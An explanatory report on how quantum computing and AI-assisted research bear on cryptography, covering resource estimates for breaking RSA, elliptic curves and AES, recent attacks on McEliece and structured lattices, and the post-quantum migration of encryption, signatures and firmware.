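AES has no known period of this kind. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, is a general search method that finds one key among N in roughly √N steps, or about 2^64 steps for AES-128. In practice, this weakens AES-128 less than the step count suggests, though many people conclude that a quantum computer turns a 128-bit key into a 64-bit one. Schneier on Security's *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* describes the effect as halving the key length. A key that weak would be insecure, since the Bitcoin network makes more than 2^64 guesses every second.

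However, Bitcoin miners can all guess at the same time, while each step of Grover's algorithm has to wait for the one before. Suppose an attacker splits the keys among 65,536 (2^16) quantum computers. Each has 2^112 keys to search, which takes 2^56 steps. Together they finish only 256 times sooner than one machine would, and the total work rises from 2^64 steps to 2^72. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is no better way to divide up the search.

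Suppose a quantum computer could run 2^64 gates (basic operations) in a row, about as many as an ordinary computer can manage in a decade. Attacking AES-128 would still need a circuit of 2^106 gates, according to *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), by the open-source developer Filippo Valsorda.

In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda calculates that at a more realistic speed of one gate per microsecond, the attacker would need 140 trillion quantum processors running for ten years. He says this would take 2^78.5 times the resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. That overstates the gap, because he counts qubits on only one side of the comparison. Counting them on both sides reduces it to about 2^68, which is still enormous.

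A superintelligent attacker could design a better quantum circuit for AES, but the circuit accounts for only about 17 of the 104.5 bits in Valsorda's estimate of the total work. The rest comes from the search for the key.

### The shrinking machine

Real qubits are prone to errors. The estimates below mostly assume one error per thousand operations, while the attacks need millions or billions of operations. Error correction solves this by spreading each "logical" qubit over many physical ones and constantly checking them for errors. The most resource-intensive operation on logical qubits is usually the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, so researchers measure the length of an attack by counting its Toffoli gates.

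Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with an error check every microsecond.

Six years later, Gidney kept these assumptions and reduced the number to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. He replaced arithmetic on huge numbers with arithmetic on remainders modulo thousands of small primes. He also packed idle qubits more tightly, which accounts for much of the saving:

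```
1,280 idle logical qubits     × 430    =  550,400
  131 active logical qubits   × 1,352  =  177,112
working area                              170,352
total physical qubits                     897,864
```

In spring 2026, two papers examined quantum attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google (2026) estimated that an attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits of the same kind. It would use either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. An attacker can do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, so the attack would take about 9 minutes from then. Google withheld the circuits but published a cryptographic proof that it has them.

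Cain, Xu and colleagues at the start-up Oratomic (2026) imagined a different machine in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Its qubits are single atoms held by laser beams, which can move them so that distant atoms interact. This allows much denser error correction, and one of their codes fits 1,480 logical qubits into 5,278 atoms.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time per key | Error check every |
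|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | microsecond |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | microsecond |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days | millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | millisecond |

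The headline figure of 10,000 atoms is for a much slower machine than the one that would take 10 days. Cain and colleagues' designs for breaking elliptic curves differ in speed about a hundredfold, so the slowest would need nearly three years per key. The assumed time of one millisecond per check is also optimistic, since a recent atomic machine took several.

The drop from 20 million to one million came entirely from better methods, because the assumed hardware stayed the same. Gidney saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten on that hardware. Lower estimates for RSA generally assume something harder to build or less well tested. For example, the "Pinnacle" design needs fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits, but Babbush and colleagues point out that each would need connections to ten others, which nobody has demonstrated. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates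 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, using qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

### An AI model improves the attack on RSA

In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved Gidney's attack, and it credits OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra with the main improvements. Gidney's circuit handles some twenty thousand small primes one at a time and does a separate table lookup for each. The new circuit shares each lookup among as many as 24 primes. It needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, compared with about 6.4 billion for the design Gidney highlighted.

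It also needs 2,433 logical qubits, compared with Gidney's 1,400 or so. Li and colleagues' smallest circuit needs 1,306, only 17 fewer than Gidney's smallest. The model therefore made the attack much shorter but hardly reduced the size of the machine, which is the main obstacle today. The saving in time is uncertain, because the new circuit uses many more of the less demanding gates and the researchers have not worked out a physical layout. Infosecurity Magazine, apparently describing this paper, reported that the work could bring forward "Q-day", when quantum computers can break today's public-key encryption.

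Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, independently published a similar idea the same month, so more than one group was able to think of sharing lookups. Their best circuit needs 2.55 billion Toffoli gates, considerably more than the AI-assisted one.

### The machines of late 2026

The best quantum computers are still far too small. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the most logical qubits anyone had demonstrated at about a hundred. The computer must also be able to run a long calculation on its qubits. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a calculation with 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits. Google's attack needs 70 million Toffoli gates, each of which takes several T gates to build.

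Error correction has improved faster. In October, Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios, which uses electrically charged atoms, stored information in a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of checking. Google's Willow chip had managed about 772 per million, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. A simple operation between two logical qubits on Helios failed more often than storage did, about 70 times per million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

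Each time Quantinuum moved to the next larger code, errors fell about twelvefold. Gidney's attack allows about one error per 10^15 rounds for each logical qubit. If each further step also cut errors twelvefold, Helios's method would reach that rate in nine more steps, using 469 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 37. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would continue that far.

### What AI can speed up

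AI helps most with the parts of the problem that an ordinary computer can check. Li and colleagues verified their circuits by simulating them, and proved limits on errors too rare for random tests to catch. Such checks let a model try many ideas quickly, as it can when attacking weakened ciphers. Researchers also use AI to search for better error-correcting codes, and Quantinuum (2026) uses it in decoders, the software that identifies errors. At the quantum computing company Infleqtion, an AI-assisted discovery halved the number of physical gates in one important operation, according to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026).

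AI could also propose better chip designs and choose more informative experiments. But somebody still has to make each chip, cool it and measure its errors, because simulations cannot capture every flaw in a real material. Quantum computers that use atoms as qubits also have to be built and tested. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms without computing on them, and in other experiments they have performed accurate operations on a few hundred. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports that a Harvard-led team demonstrated error correction with 448 atoms in November 2025. Combining these abilities in one large machine will take a lot of engineering.

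A superintelligent attacker might need fewer attempts than human engineers to build a large enough quantum computer, but it would still need a laboratory, or access to somebody else's. It could also keep shrinking the attack until it could run on an existing machine. The smallest published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve uses about 1,100 logical qubits and more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. That is at least ten times as many logical qubits as anyone has demonstrated, but nobody has proved that an attack needs that many.

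### Forecasts and sceptics

Until recently, many people assumed that a code-breaking quantum computer would arrive by 2035, according to APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026). Michele Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed 26 experts for the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). On average, the experts put the chance of such a computer within ten years at 28% to 49%, depending on how their answers are interpreted (*Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*). The previous year's range was 19% to 34% (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, 2024).

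The newer survey came out on 9 March 2026, just before the Google and Oratomic papers, so the same experts might now give higher figures. But both authors work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses. Project Eleven (2026), a company that helps protect blockchains from such attacks, gives 2033 as its baseline.

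Simple extrapolation gives very different dates for different kinds of machine. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) makes a "wild guess" that Google could double its number of qubits every 18 months. Google would then reach one million qubits in 2045 and 20 million in 2052. At the same rate, Harvard's 448-atom machine would grow to 26,000 atoms in 2034. These dates ignore speed and error rates, but they show how much the timing depends on whether atomic machines can be made larger.

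Sceptics think even the 2030s would be early for a code-breaking quantum computer. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, argues that publicly known progress does not support expecting one within five years, and that ten is ambitious. Experimenters keep factoring 15 because arithmetic modulo 15 is unusually easy. Factoring even 21 is much harder, and experiments that claim to do it usually rely on hints.

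This is good evidence that today's machines are weak, but a poor guide to how much warning we will get. A quantum computer needs working error correction before it can factor numbers of any real size, and after that larger numbers may follow quickly. Babbush and colleagues warn that little time might pass between breaking a 32-bit elliptic curve and a 256-bit one. Progress may also become secret, and they think people might first learn of a code-breaking machine when someone uses it to steal cryptocurrency.

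Valsorda replies to the sceptics that people responsible for others' security must be sure the machine won't exist in 2030 before they can accept the risk. He does not see how a non-expert could put the chance below 1% when experts are worried. By comparison, a reviewer once objected to one of his designs because an attacker with enormous resources would have a 1 in 537 million chance of success.

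Valsorda's argument holds even if the sceptics are right about the most likely date. It applies to RSA and elliptic curves because the attack on them is already known and needs only a quantum computer able to run it. It doesn't extend to every imaginable attack, and Valsorda himself opposes replacing AES-128 as a precaution because the effort would be more useful elsewhere.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

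In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an attacker records encrypted traffic now, stores it, and breaks the key agreement once they have a quantum computer. This does not work in the same way for signatures, because forging a login achieves nothing after the website has changed its keys.

Operators of the first machines would have to choose which connections to attack, because TLS 1.3 uses new key shares for every connection and each recorded one takes a separate attack. At 18 minutes per attack, Google's hypothetical machine could decrypt about 80 connections a day, while the faster of Oratomic's designs could decrypt about 36 a year. At these rates, the threat would be serious for an embassy but small for most people shopping online.

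Mosca proposed a simple test of whether to worry. Let x be how many years the data must stay secret, y how many years it will take to replace the encryption, and z how many years remain until someone can break it. If x + y > z, some of the data is at risk. Suppose the replacement takes five years:

| Data | x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 < 10, so safe |
| Card number | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 > 7, so the last year's traffic is at risk |
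| Medical record | 30 | 5 | 10 | 35 > 10, so all five years' traffic is at risk |

Even replacing the encryption tonight would not be enough for the medical record, because it stays sensitive for 30 years and the machine would arrive in 10. Anything an attacker recorded in the past 20 years would still be sensitive when the machine arrived, and new encryption cannot protect a copy the attacker already has.

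Mosca's test also applies to attacks that use ordinary computers. If Mozilla is right that a well-resourced state could now break a widely used public-key system this way, then z is already zero for that system.

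## Will the quantum-resistant replacements hold?

The replacements for RSA and elliptic curves also depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them, even with a quantum computer. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets strangers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are signature schemes. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on closely related lattice problems, so one discovery could weaken both.

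### Equations with small errors

Both lattice standards use a problem named "learning with errors", which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. In a toy version, the owner picks two secret numbers, a = 3 and b = 5, and publishes equations about them modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder on division by 17. The owner adds a small random error to each result:

```
4×3 +  7×5 + 1  leaves 14      published:   4a +  7b ≈ 14
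9×3 +  2×5 − 1  leaves  2      published:   9a +  2b ≈ 2
2×3 + 13×5 + 0  leaves  3      published:   2a + 13b ≈ 3
```

Without the errors, anyone could find a and b by school algebra. With them, the same method goes wrong. To remove a, an attacker multiplies the first equation by 9 and the second by 4, then subtracts:

```
55b ≈ 118      modulo 17:  4b ≈ 16      so b = 4
```

The correct answer is 5. Multiplying and subtracting turned the original errors of 1 and −1 into an error of 13, which is the same as −4 modulo 17, so one step of algebra made the error four times as large.

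An attacker can still solve the toy version by testing all 289 pairs of numbers. ML-KEM-768, the version browsers generally use, has 768 unknowns and works modulo 3329. Removing that many unknowns one at a time would make the errors so large that the last equation would look random.

The correct results for every possible secret form a regular grid of points, called a lattice. In this example, the correct results are the grid point (13, 3, 3), and the published results, (14, 2, 3), are a point close to it. Finding the secret means finding the grid point nearest to the published one, which is easy in three dimensions but extremely slow in hundreds. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the time for a leading method as roughly 2^(0.292d) steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257d) on a quantum one, where d is the number of dimensions.

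A stranger can use the published equations to send the owner a secret bit. The stranger adds some of them together, for example the first and third, to get 6a + 3b ≈ 0. To send a 0, the stranger sends this sum unchanged. To send a 1, the stranger first adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side. The owner knows that 6×3 + 3×5 leaves 16, and subtracts that from the number received:

```
bit 0:   0 − 16 leaves 1, which is close to 0
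bit 1:   8 − 16 leaves 9, which is close to 8
```

The errors are small enough that the owner can still recover the bit, but they hide it from everyone else. ML-KEM uses a faster version of this idea. An ML-DSA public key is also a set of equations with errors, and the owner signs a message by proving that they know the secret without revealing it.

Regev gave a good reason to believe that the learning-with-errors problem is hard. He proved that anyone who could solve random examples of it could also use a quantum computer to find approximate solutions to the hardest cases of some standard lattice problems. RSA has no comparable guarantee. But nobody has proved that these lattice problems are hard even in their hardest cases, and Regev's proof is too loose for engineers to use in choosing key sizes.

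### Smaller keys and more structure

Regev's original version needs large keys because every equation has its own random numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by deriving many equations from one. In the toy version, the row (4, 7) could produce a second row, (−7, 4), by moving the last number to the front and changing its sign. The real standards do this with rows of 256 numbers. A lattice with this regularity is called "structured".

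The alternatives have different drawbacks. The table gives sizes in bytes for the smallest version that each scheme's designers specified, whether or not it has become a standard.

| Family | Example | Public key | Encrypted key or signature | Idea dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured lattice | ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 | 2010 |
| Structured lattice, signature | ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2010 |
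| Unstructured lattice | FrodoKEM-640 | 9,616 | about 9,700 | 2005 |
| Error-correcting code, hidden | Classic McEliece | 261,120 | 96 | 1978 |
| Error-correcting code, public | HQC | about 2,200 | about 4,400 | 2016 |
| Hash function, signature | SLH-DSA | 32 | 7,856 | 1979 |

NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM because it uses different mathematics, according to SecurityWeek. The HQC standard is not yet final.

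Hash-based signatures need the fewest new assumptions. Nearly every signature scheme already hashes the message, so an attacker who could defeat the hash function could usually forge signatures in the other schemes too. Canada's Cyber Centre notes that SLH-DSA is slower than ML-DSA and has larger signatures. The more serious limitation, as in Minicrypt, is that nobody knows a practical way for strangers to agree on a key using hash functions alone, so hash-based methods can replace ML-DSA but not ML-KEM.

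### SIKE and Rainbow

Two candidates for NIST's standards failed in 2022, and neither attack used a quantum computer. Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round. His attack recovered a key for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a key-agreement method with unusually small keys. Their program took about an hour on one processor core. In SIKE, each side's secret was a route from one elliptic curve to another. For both sides to reach the same curve, each had to publish where its route sent certain points. Castryck and Decru recovered the route from these points using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Their method runs in polynomial time, so longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

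The theorem was 25 years old, and SIKE's underlying method was 11. Few people knew both fields well enough to connect them. An AI model that has read nearly all published mathematics is less likely to miss such a connection.

### McEliece after 48 years

Robert McEliece's 1978 encryption system had a reputation as the cautious choice. It uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a recipient can repair damaged data. A simple code repeats every bit three times, so that a majority vote can correct one flipped bit in each group of three. In McEliece's system, the recipient picks a much better code and publishes a scrambled description of it that looks random. The sender uses this description to encode a message, then deliberately flips some bits, 64 out of 3,488 in the smallest modern version. Only the recipient knows the hidden code and can efficiently correct the errors.

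*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) presents a much faster way to tell a McEliece public key from random data. The test is a little like drawing a circle through three points and checking whether it passes through a fourth. Four random points nearly always fail. The columns of a McEliece key similarly lie on a hidden curve, so equations that fit all but one of the columns also fit the last one.

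The test can distinguish a McEliece key from random data but does not break it, and McEliece's designers had never claimed that their keys look random. Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, reports estimates of 2^114 to 2^124 operations for the test, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for decrypting a message without using the key's hidden structure. The test would need at least 13 exabytes of memory. The researchers found the main idea without AI, after failing to build something else, but used OpenAI's Codex to check results, draft some of the proofs and improve the estimates of the computing resources needed.

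Within two weeks, Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, proposed a way to get from recognising a key to recovering it. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, objected that experiments contradicted one of the method's assumptions. Vedenev replaced the method in October and maintains that the objection no longer applies. In the November revision, Vedenev estimates that attacking the full-size versions would take 2^90 to 2^101 operations, not counting the work of moving data in and out of memory. Vedenev also solved three public challenges with small keys, two of them previously unsolved.

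Nobody has recovered a full-size key. The estimates depend on patterns that researchers have checked only in much smaller examples. In one analysis that Fernandez cites, a single run would take 7 to 420 years on a large purpose-built machine, and some keys might need more than a thousand runs. If the estimates are right, McEliece is roughly what Aumasson would call "wounded".

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had recommended McEliece since 2020. On 29 September it advised against using the system in new products, although it saw no practical attack on the versions it recommends. The international standards body ISO had standardised McEliece only that June. This attack does not apply to HQC because HQC does not hide a special code; its decoder is public, and its security depends on a different secret.

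In a June 2026 reply, McEliece's designers dismissed an attack conjectured to need 2^610 operations against the smallest version (Classic McEliece, 2026). Less than five months later, the lowest estimates were around 2^90. The difference came from new ideas rather than faster computers.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

Two recent claims of quantum algorithms that would threaten lattice-based cryptography have not held up. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, then withdrew the claim that month after two researchers independently found a bug. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, nevertheless took the episode as a sign that quantum attacks on lattices were far less explored than classical ones. In August 2026 Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*,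 claimed to solve a closely related problem. Other researchers found a counterexample to a key step within days and later proved that the procedure discards information it needs. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that Simon's latest reply does not repair it.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The most prominent presents a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. One independent researcher told NPR that the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

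An algorithm like this can be better in the long run and useless at the sizes people use. The second column below uses an invented quasi-polynomial formula, 2^((log2 n)^3), and the third uses the quantum method whose time Fernandez gives as 2^(0.257n):

| Dimensions | Invented quasi-polynomial method | Exponential method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^1000 | 2^263 |
| 4,096 | 2^1728 | 2^1053 |
| 8,192 | 2^2197 | 2^2105 |
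| 16,384 | 2^2744 | 2^4211 |

The quasi-polynomial method wins only in the last row. Anthropic's algorithm likewise overtakes older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members come from institutions including MIT and Stanford, assessed the papers. It found that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits (about 2^1000), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). If every atom in the observable universe had performed a million billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would have only about 113 digits.

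Some coverage confused the number of operations the attack needs with the number of qubits. NPR reported that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the universe. A quantum computer reuses its qubits, so we can't infer how many it needs from the number of operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) puts the requirement at billions of reliable qubits, but gives no calculation. The attack is infeasible at present in either case, but the distinction matters because a better algorithm could reduce the number of operations without requiring a larger machine.

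The review group is concerned about how security grows with key size. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, their resistance to quantum attack would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The algorithm works on lattices made of a small number of structured blocks, so enlarging the standards in this way presumably means making the blocks longer. ML-KEM's three sizes instead use two, three or four blocks of the same length.

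The other three papers are better news, at least for unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they show how solving one lattice problem can help to solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing methods work. Such links between problems help defenders because they show that breaking a cipher would also mean solving a problem that people have studied for longer. The review group, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the findings strengthen the theoretical foundations of unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured systems, or in classical attacks on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured.

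Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. This seems about right. Before these papers, defenders of ML-KEM could point out that the best known attacks made no use of its structure, an argument Bernstein had quoted critically on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) in June. The best attacks at real key sizes still don't use the structure, but a quantum algorithm now does, and it outperforms the others when keys are large enough.

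The review group expects improvements soon, but they would have to cut the computation the method needs by hundreds of powers of two just to match existing attacks, which are also impractical. The McEliece case shows that estimates can fall that far in a few months, so the size of the gap is little reassurance by itself. An explanation of why the method cannot work well on small lattices would be more reassuring, but nobody has published one.

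### Why the advice is still to switch

The group recommends that organisations keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, and that those using the current standards choose the highest security level their application can support. Delay would leave them with RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break far more easily. Google's attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 2^26 Toffoli gates, while the new attack on lattices needs roughly 2^1000 operations. Even someone who distrusts lattices should therefore prefer them to elliptic curves alone.

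NIST responded on 3 December by reaffirming its confidence in the post-quantum standards and telling organisations to move faster, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also said it would publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

The review group wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key systems based on different designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST has finished only one post-quantum standard for general key agreement, and a superintelligent attacker might be able to break it with a single good idea.

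Some people would avoid lattices wherever they can. Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, said the result vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely only on hash-based signatures, and invited other blockchains to do the same, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). This makes sense for a blockchain, which mainly needs signatures and may have to protect the same coins for decades. However, a hash-based SLH-DSA signature is more than 120 times as large as one of Bitcoin's current signatures. A messaging app could not rely on hash-based signatures alone, because it also needs key agreement.

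Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin pointed out that hash functions could not fully replace learning with errors, which also makes it possible to compute on encrypted data. A server could, for example, add up salaries without being able to read them. Buterin wrote that "we desperately need alternative programmable-cryptography-friendly primitives", at least as a backup. AI might help to find them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, said that if Anthropic's results hold up, AI should have a role in designing future standards. But finding a new method is harder to automate than finding an attack, because no test can show that a new cipher will resist every attack.

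### Hybrids

A hybrid combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both. In the hybrid that browsers now use, the browser and website agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then derive the session key from both. Someone who learns only one secret cannot calculate the key. NIST compares this to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

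Combining ML-KEM-768 with an elliptic curve in a hybrid key exchange adds less than 3% to the data sent. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives the sizes as 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM-768 and 64 for the elliptic curve. EU and German guidance requires hybrids for key exchange, while US and British guidance does not, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC*. Bernstein has argued against dropping hybrids, which he calls "a broadly deployed low-cost mitigation". Hybrids add some complexity, and more code means more chances for mistakes. But researchers broke SIKE on an ordinary computer after years of review, and anyone who had combined it with an elliptic curve would still have had the curve's protection.

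That protection lasts only until someone builds a quantum computer that can break elliptic curves. If ML-KEM has also been broken by then, an attacker who recorded a conversation today could decrypt it. Ivezic therefore prefers to combine two post-quantum methods from different families, as the VPN company Mullvad does with ML-KEM and McEliece. The case for this became stronger in December, when suspicion fell on the elliptic curve P-256. If ordinary computers can weaken elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve half of today's usual hybrid may already offer less protection than its designers expected.

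A pair from different families is also safer against a superintelligent attacker, though how much safer is hard to say. If such an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each method and the two chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of breaking both. But the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because an attacker that is good at finding hidden structure in lattices is probably also good at finding it in codes.

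### Crypto-agility

Even a good hybrid may need replacing, so the review group also recommends systems that can change methods quickly, an ability known as crypto-agility. TLS already has some of it, because the browser's first message lists the methods it supports and the server chooses one. A browser maker can add a new method in an update, let websites adopt it gradually, and later remove the old one.

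When a browser and server can choose among several cryptographic methods, an attacker between them could try to delete the strong ones from the browser's list, leaving only one that the attacker can break. TLS 1.3 guards against this by having both sides check the whole conversation, including the list, before they send any private data. The check fails if the attacker can break the weak method during the connection and forge the server's signature, so agility must include switching off old methods.

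Many organisations do not know everywhere they use old encryption methods. Applications and devices often come with their own cryptographic code, so replacing one algorithm can mean updating hundreds of products from different suppliers. Security companies that spoke to MeriTalk recommend keeping a running inventory of the cryptography in use. Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler suggested judging readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when cryptographic recommendations change.

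### Encryption first, signatures later

By December 2026, post-quantum encryption protected 73% of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* (2026). Patton and Schwabe had put the figure at just over 35% in 2025. A few browser makers and large hosting companies account for much of this progress, since each can upgrade millions of connections with one software update. Cloudflare's customers are not typical of all computer systems, and the figure does not cover certificates.

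The switch to post-quantum encryption is slower elsewhere. Microsoft has added post-quantum methods to Windows 11 but leaves them off by default, according to *Latest Quantum Security, PQC, Post-Quantum, Crypto-Agility News* (2026). In October, the US Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and that some had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

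MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* and Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) give the following US deadlines, which NIST may now bring forward.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2030 | Federal agencies must support TLS 1.3 |
| 31 December 2030 | The most sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum key agreement |
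| 31 December 2031 | The same systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2030 | NIST "deprecates" RSA and elliptic curves, so users may continue only at their own risk |
| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows them for protecting data |

Companies can move sooner. Cloudflare aims to make all its services fully post-quantum by 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Signatures come later partly because nobody can use a future quantum computer to impersonate a website today. They are also harder to replace. A typical visit to a secure website involves about five signatures and two public keys, counting those in the certificates. These take up less than 500 bytes with a 256-bit elliptic curve but nearly 15,000 with the smallest version of ML-DSA, which can slow the start of the connection. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, warns in *Post-Quantum Cryptography for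 Engineers* that the change may force engineers to redesign some protocols.

A website's new certificate also does not protect visitors whose browsers still accept the old kind. An attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures can impersonate a website that has switched to ML-DSA by presenting a forged elliptic-curve certificate. A key agreement upgrade protects a conversation as soon as both sides have made it, but a signature upgrade takes full effect only when everyone stops trusting the old signatures. Any website or device that has not switched by then stops working.

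Firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a device, is harder still. Before a device installs an update, it checks the manufacturer's signature against a public key. Manufacturers often store that key, or the code that checks the signature, in memory that nobody can rewrite, so that an intruder can't replace it. This can also prevent the manufacturer from switching to a new signature scheme. If an attacker learns to forge the old signatures, every device of that model will accept malicious updates, and the manufacturer may have no way to repair them remotely.

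The NSA told operators of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and plan for replacing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. New equipment also needs spare memory and processing power for algorithms that do not exist yet. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026) gives the example of an electricity substation that a country expects to use for a decade, and recommends that buyers write the cost of changing its cryptography into the contract.

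Firmware is also where hash-based signatures fit best. They add a few thousand bytes, which hardly matters in an update of several megabytes, and a device only occasionally needs to check one. A manufacturer that must choose a signature scheme now and cannot change it for 20 years has good reason to choose the one whose security depends on the fewest assumptions.

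## If the encryption holds, how could an attacker still get in?

Even if an organisation switches to a well-chosen hybrid encryption scheme and nobody can break either half, most attackers will carry on as before, because they were never attacking the encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The intruders exploited an internet-facing program, sent a deceptive "phishing" message, misused a real account or exploited a remote-access service, none of which requires breaking a cipher.

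Somebody has to turn the mathematics of encryption into software, run it on a chip, connect it to a network and leave people to configure and use it. Any of these steps can introduce a flaw that no proof about the cipher covers. Schneier has been making this point since 2000, and in 2016 he put it as "math has no agency". It underlies his distinction between cryptography, which favours the defender, and computer security, which favours neither side for long.

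The attacks on HAWK and 7-round AES soon outdated his remark that AI wasn't advancing cryptography. The distinction has held so far, except for schemes like SIKE, which longer keys could not have made secure.

### Following one message

When Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, her phone holds the text before encrypting it and Bob's phone holds it after decrypting it. An attacker who has broken into either phone can therefore read the message without a key.

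The phone also needs random numbers to make its keys. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a free operating system, removed some code after a checking tool flagged it. That code had fed randomness into the key generator, and without it almost the only thing that varied was a number with at most 32,768 possible values. For nearly two years, Debian machines made 2,048-bit keys with only about 15 bits of security.

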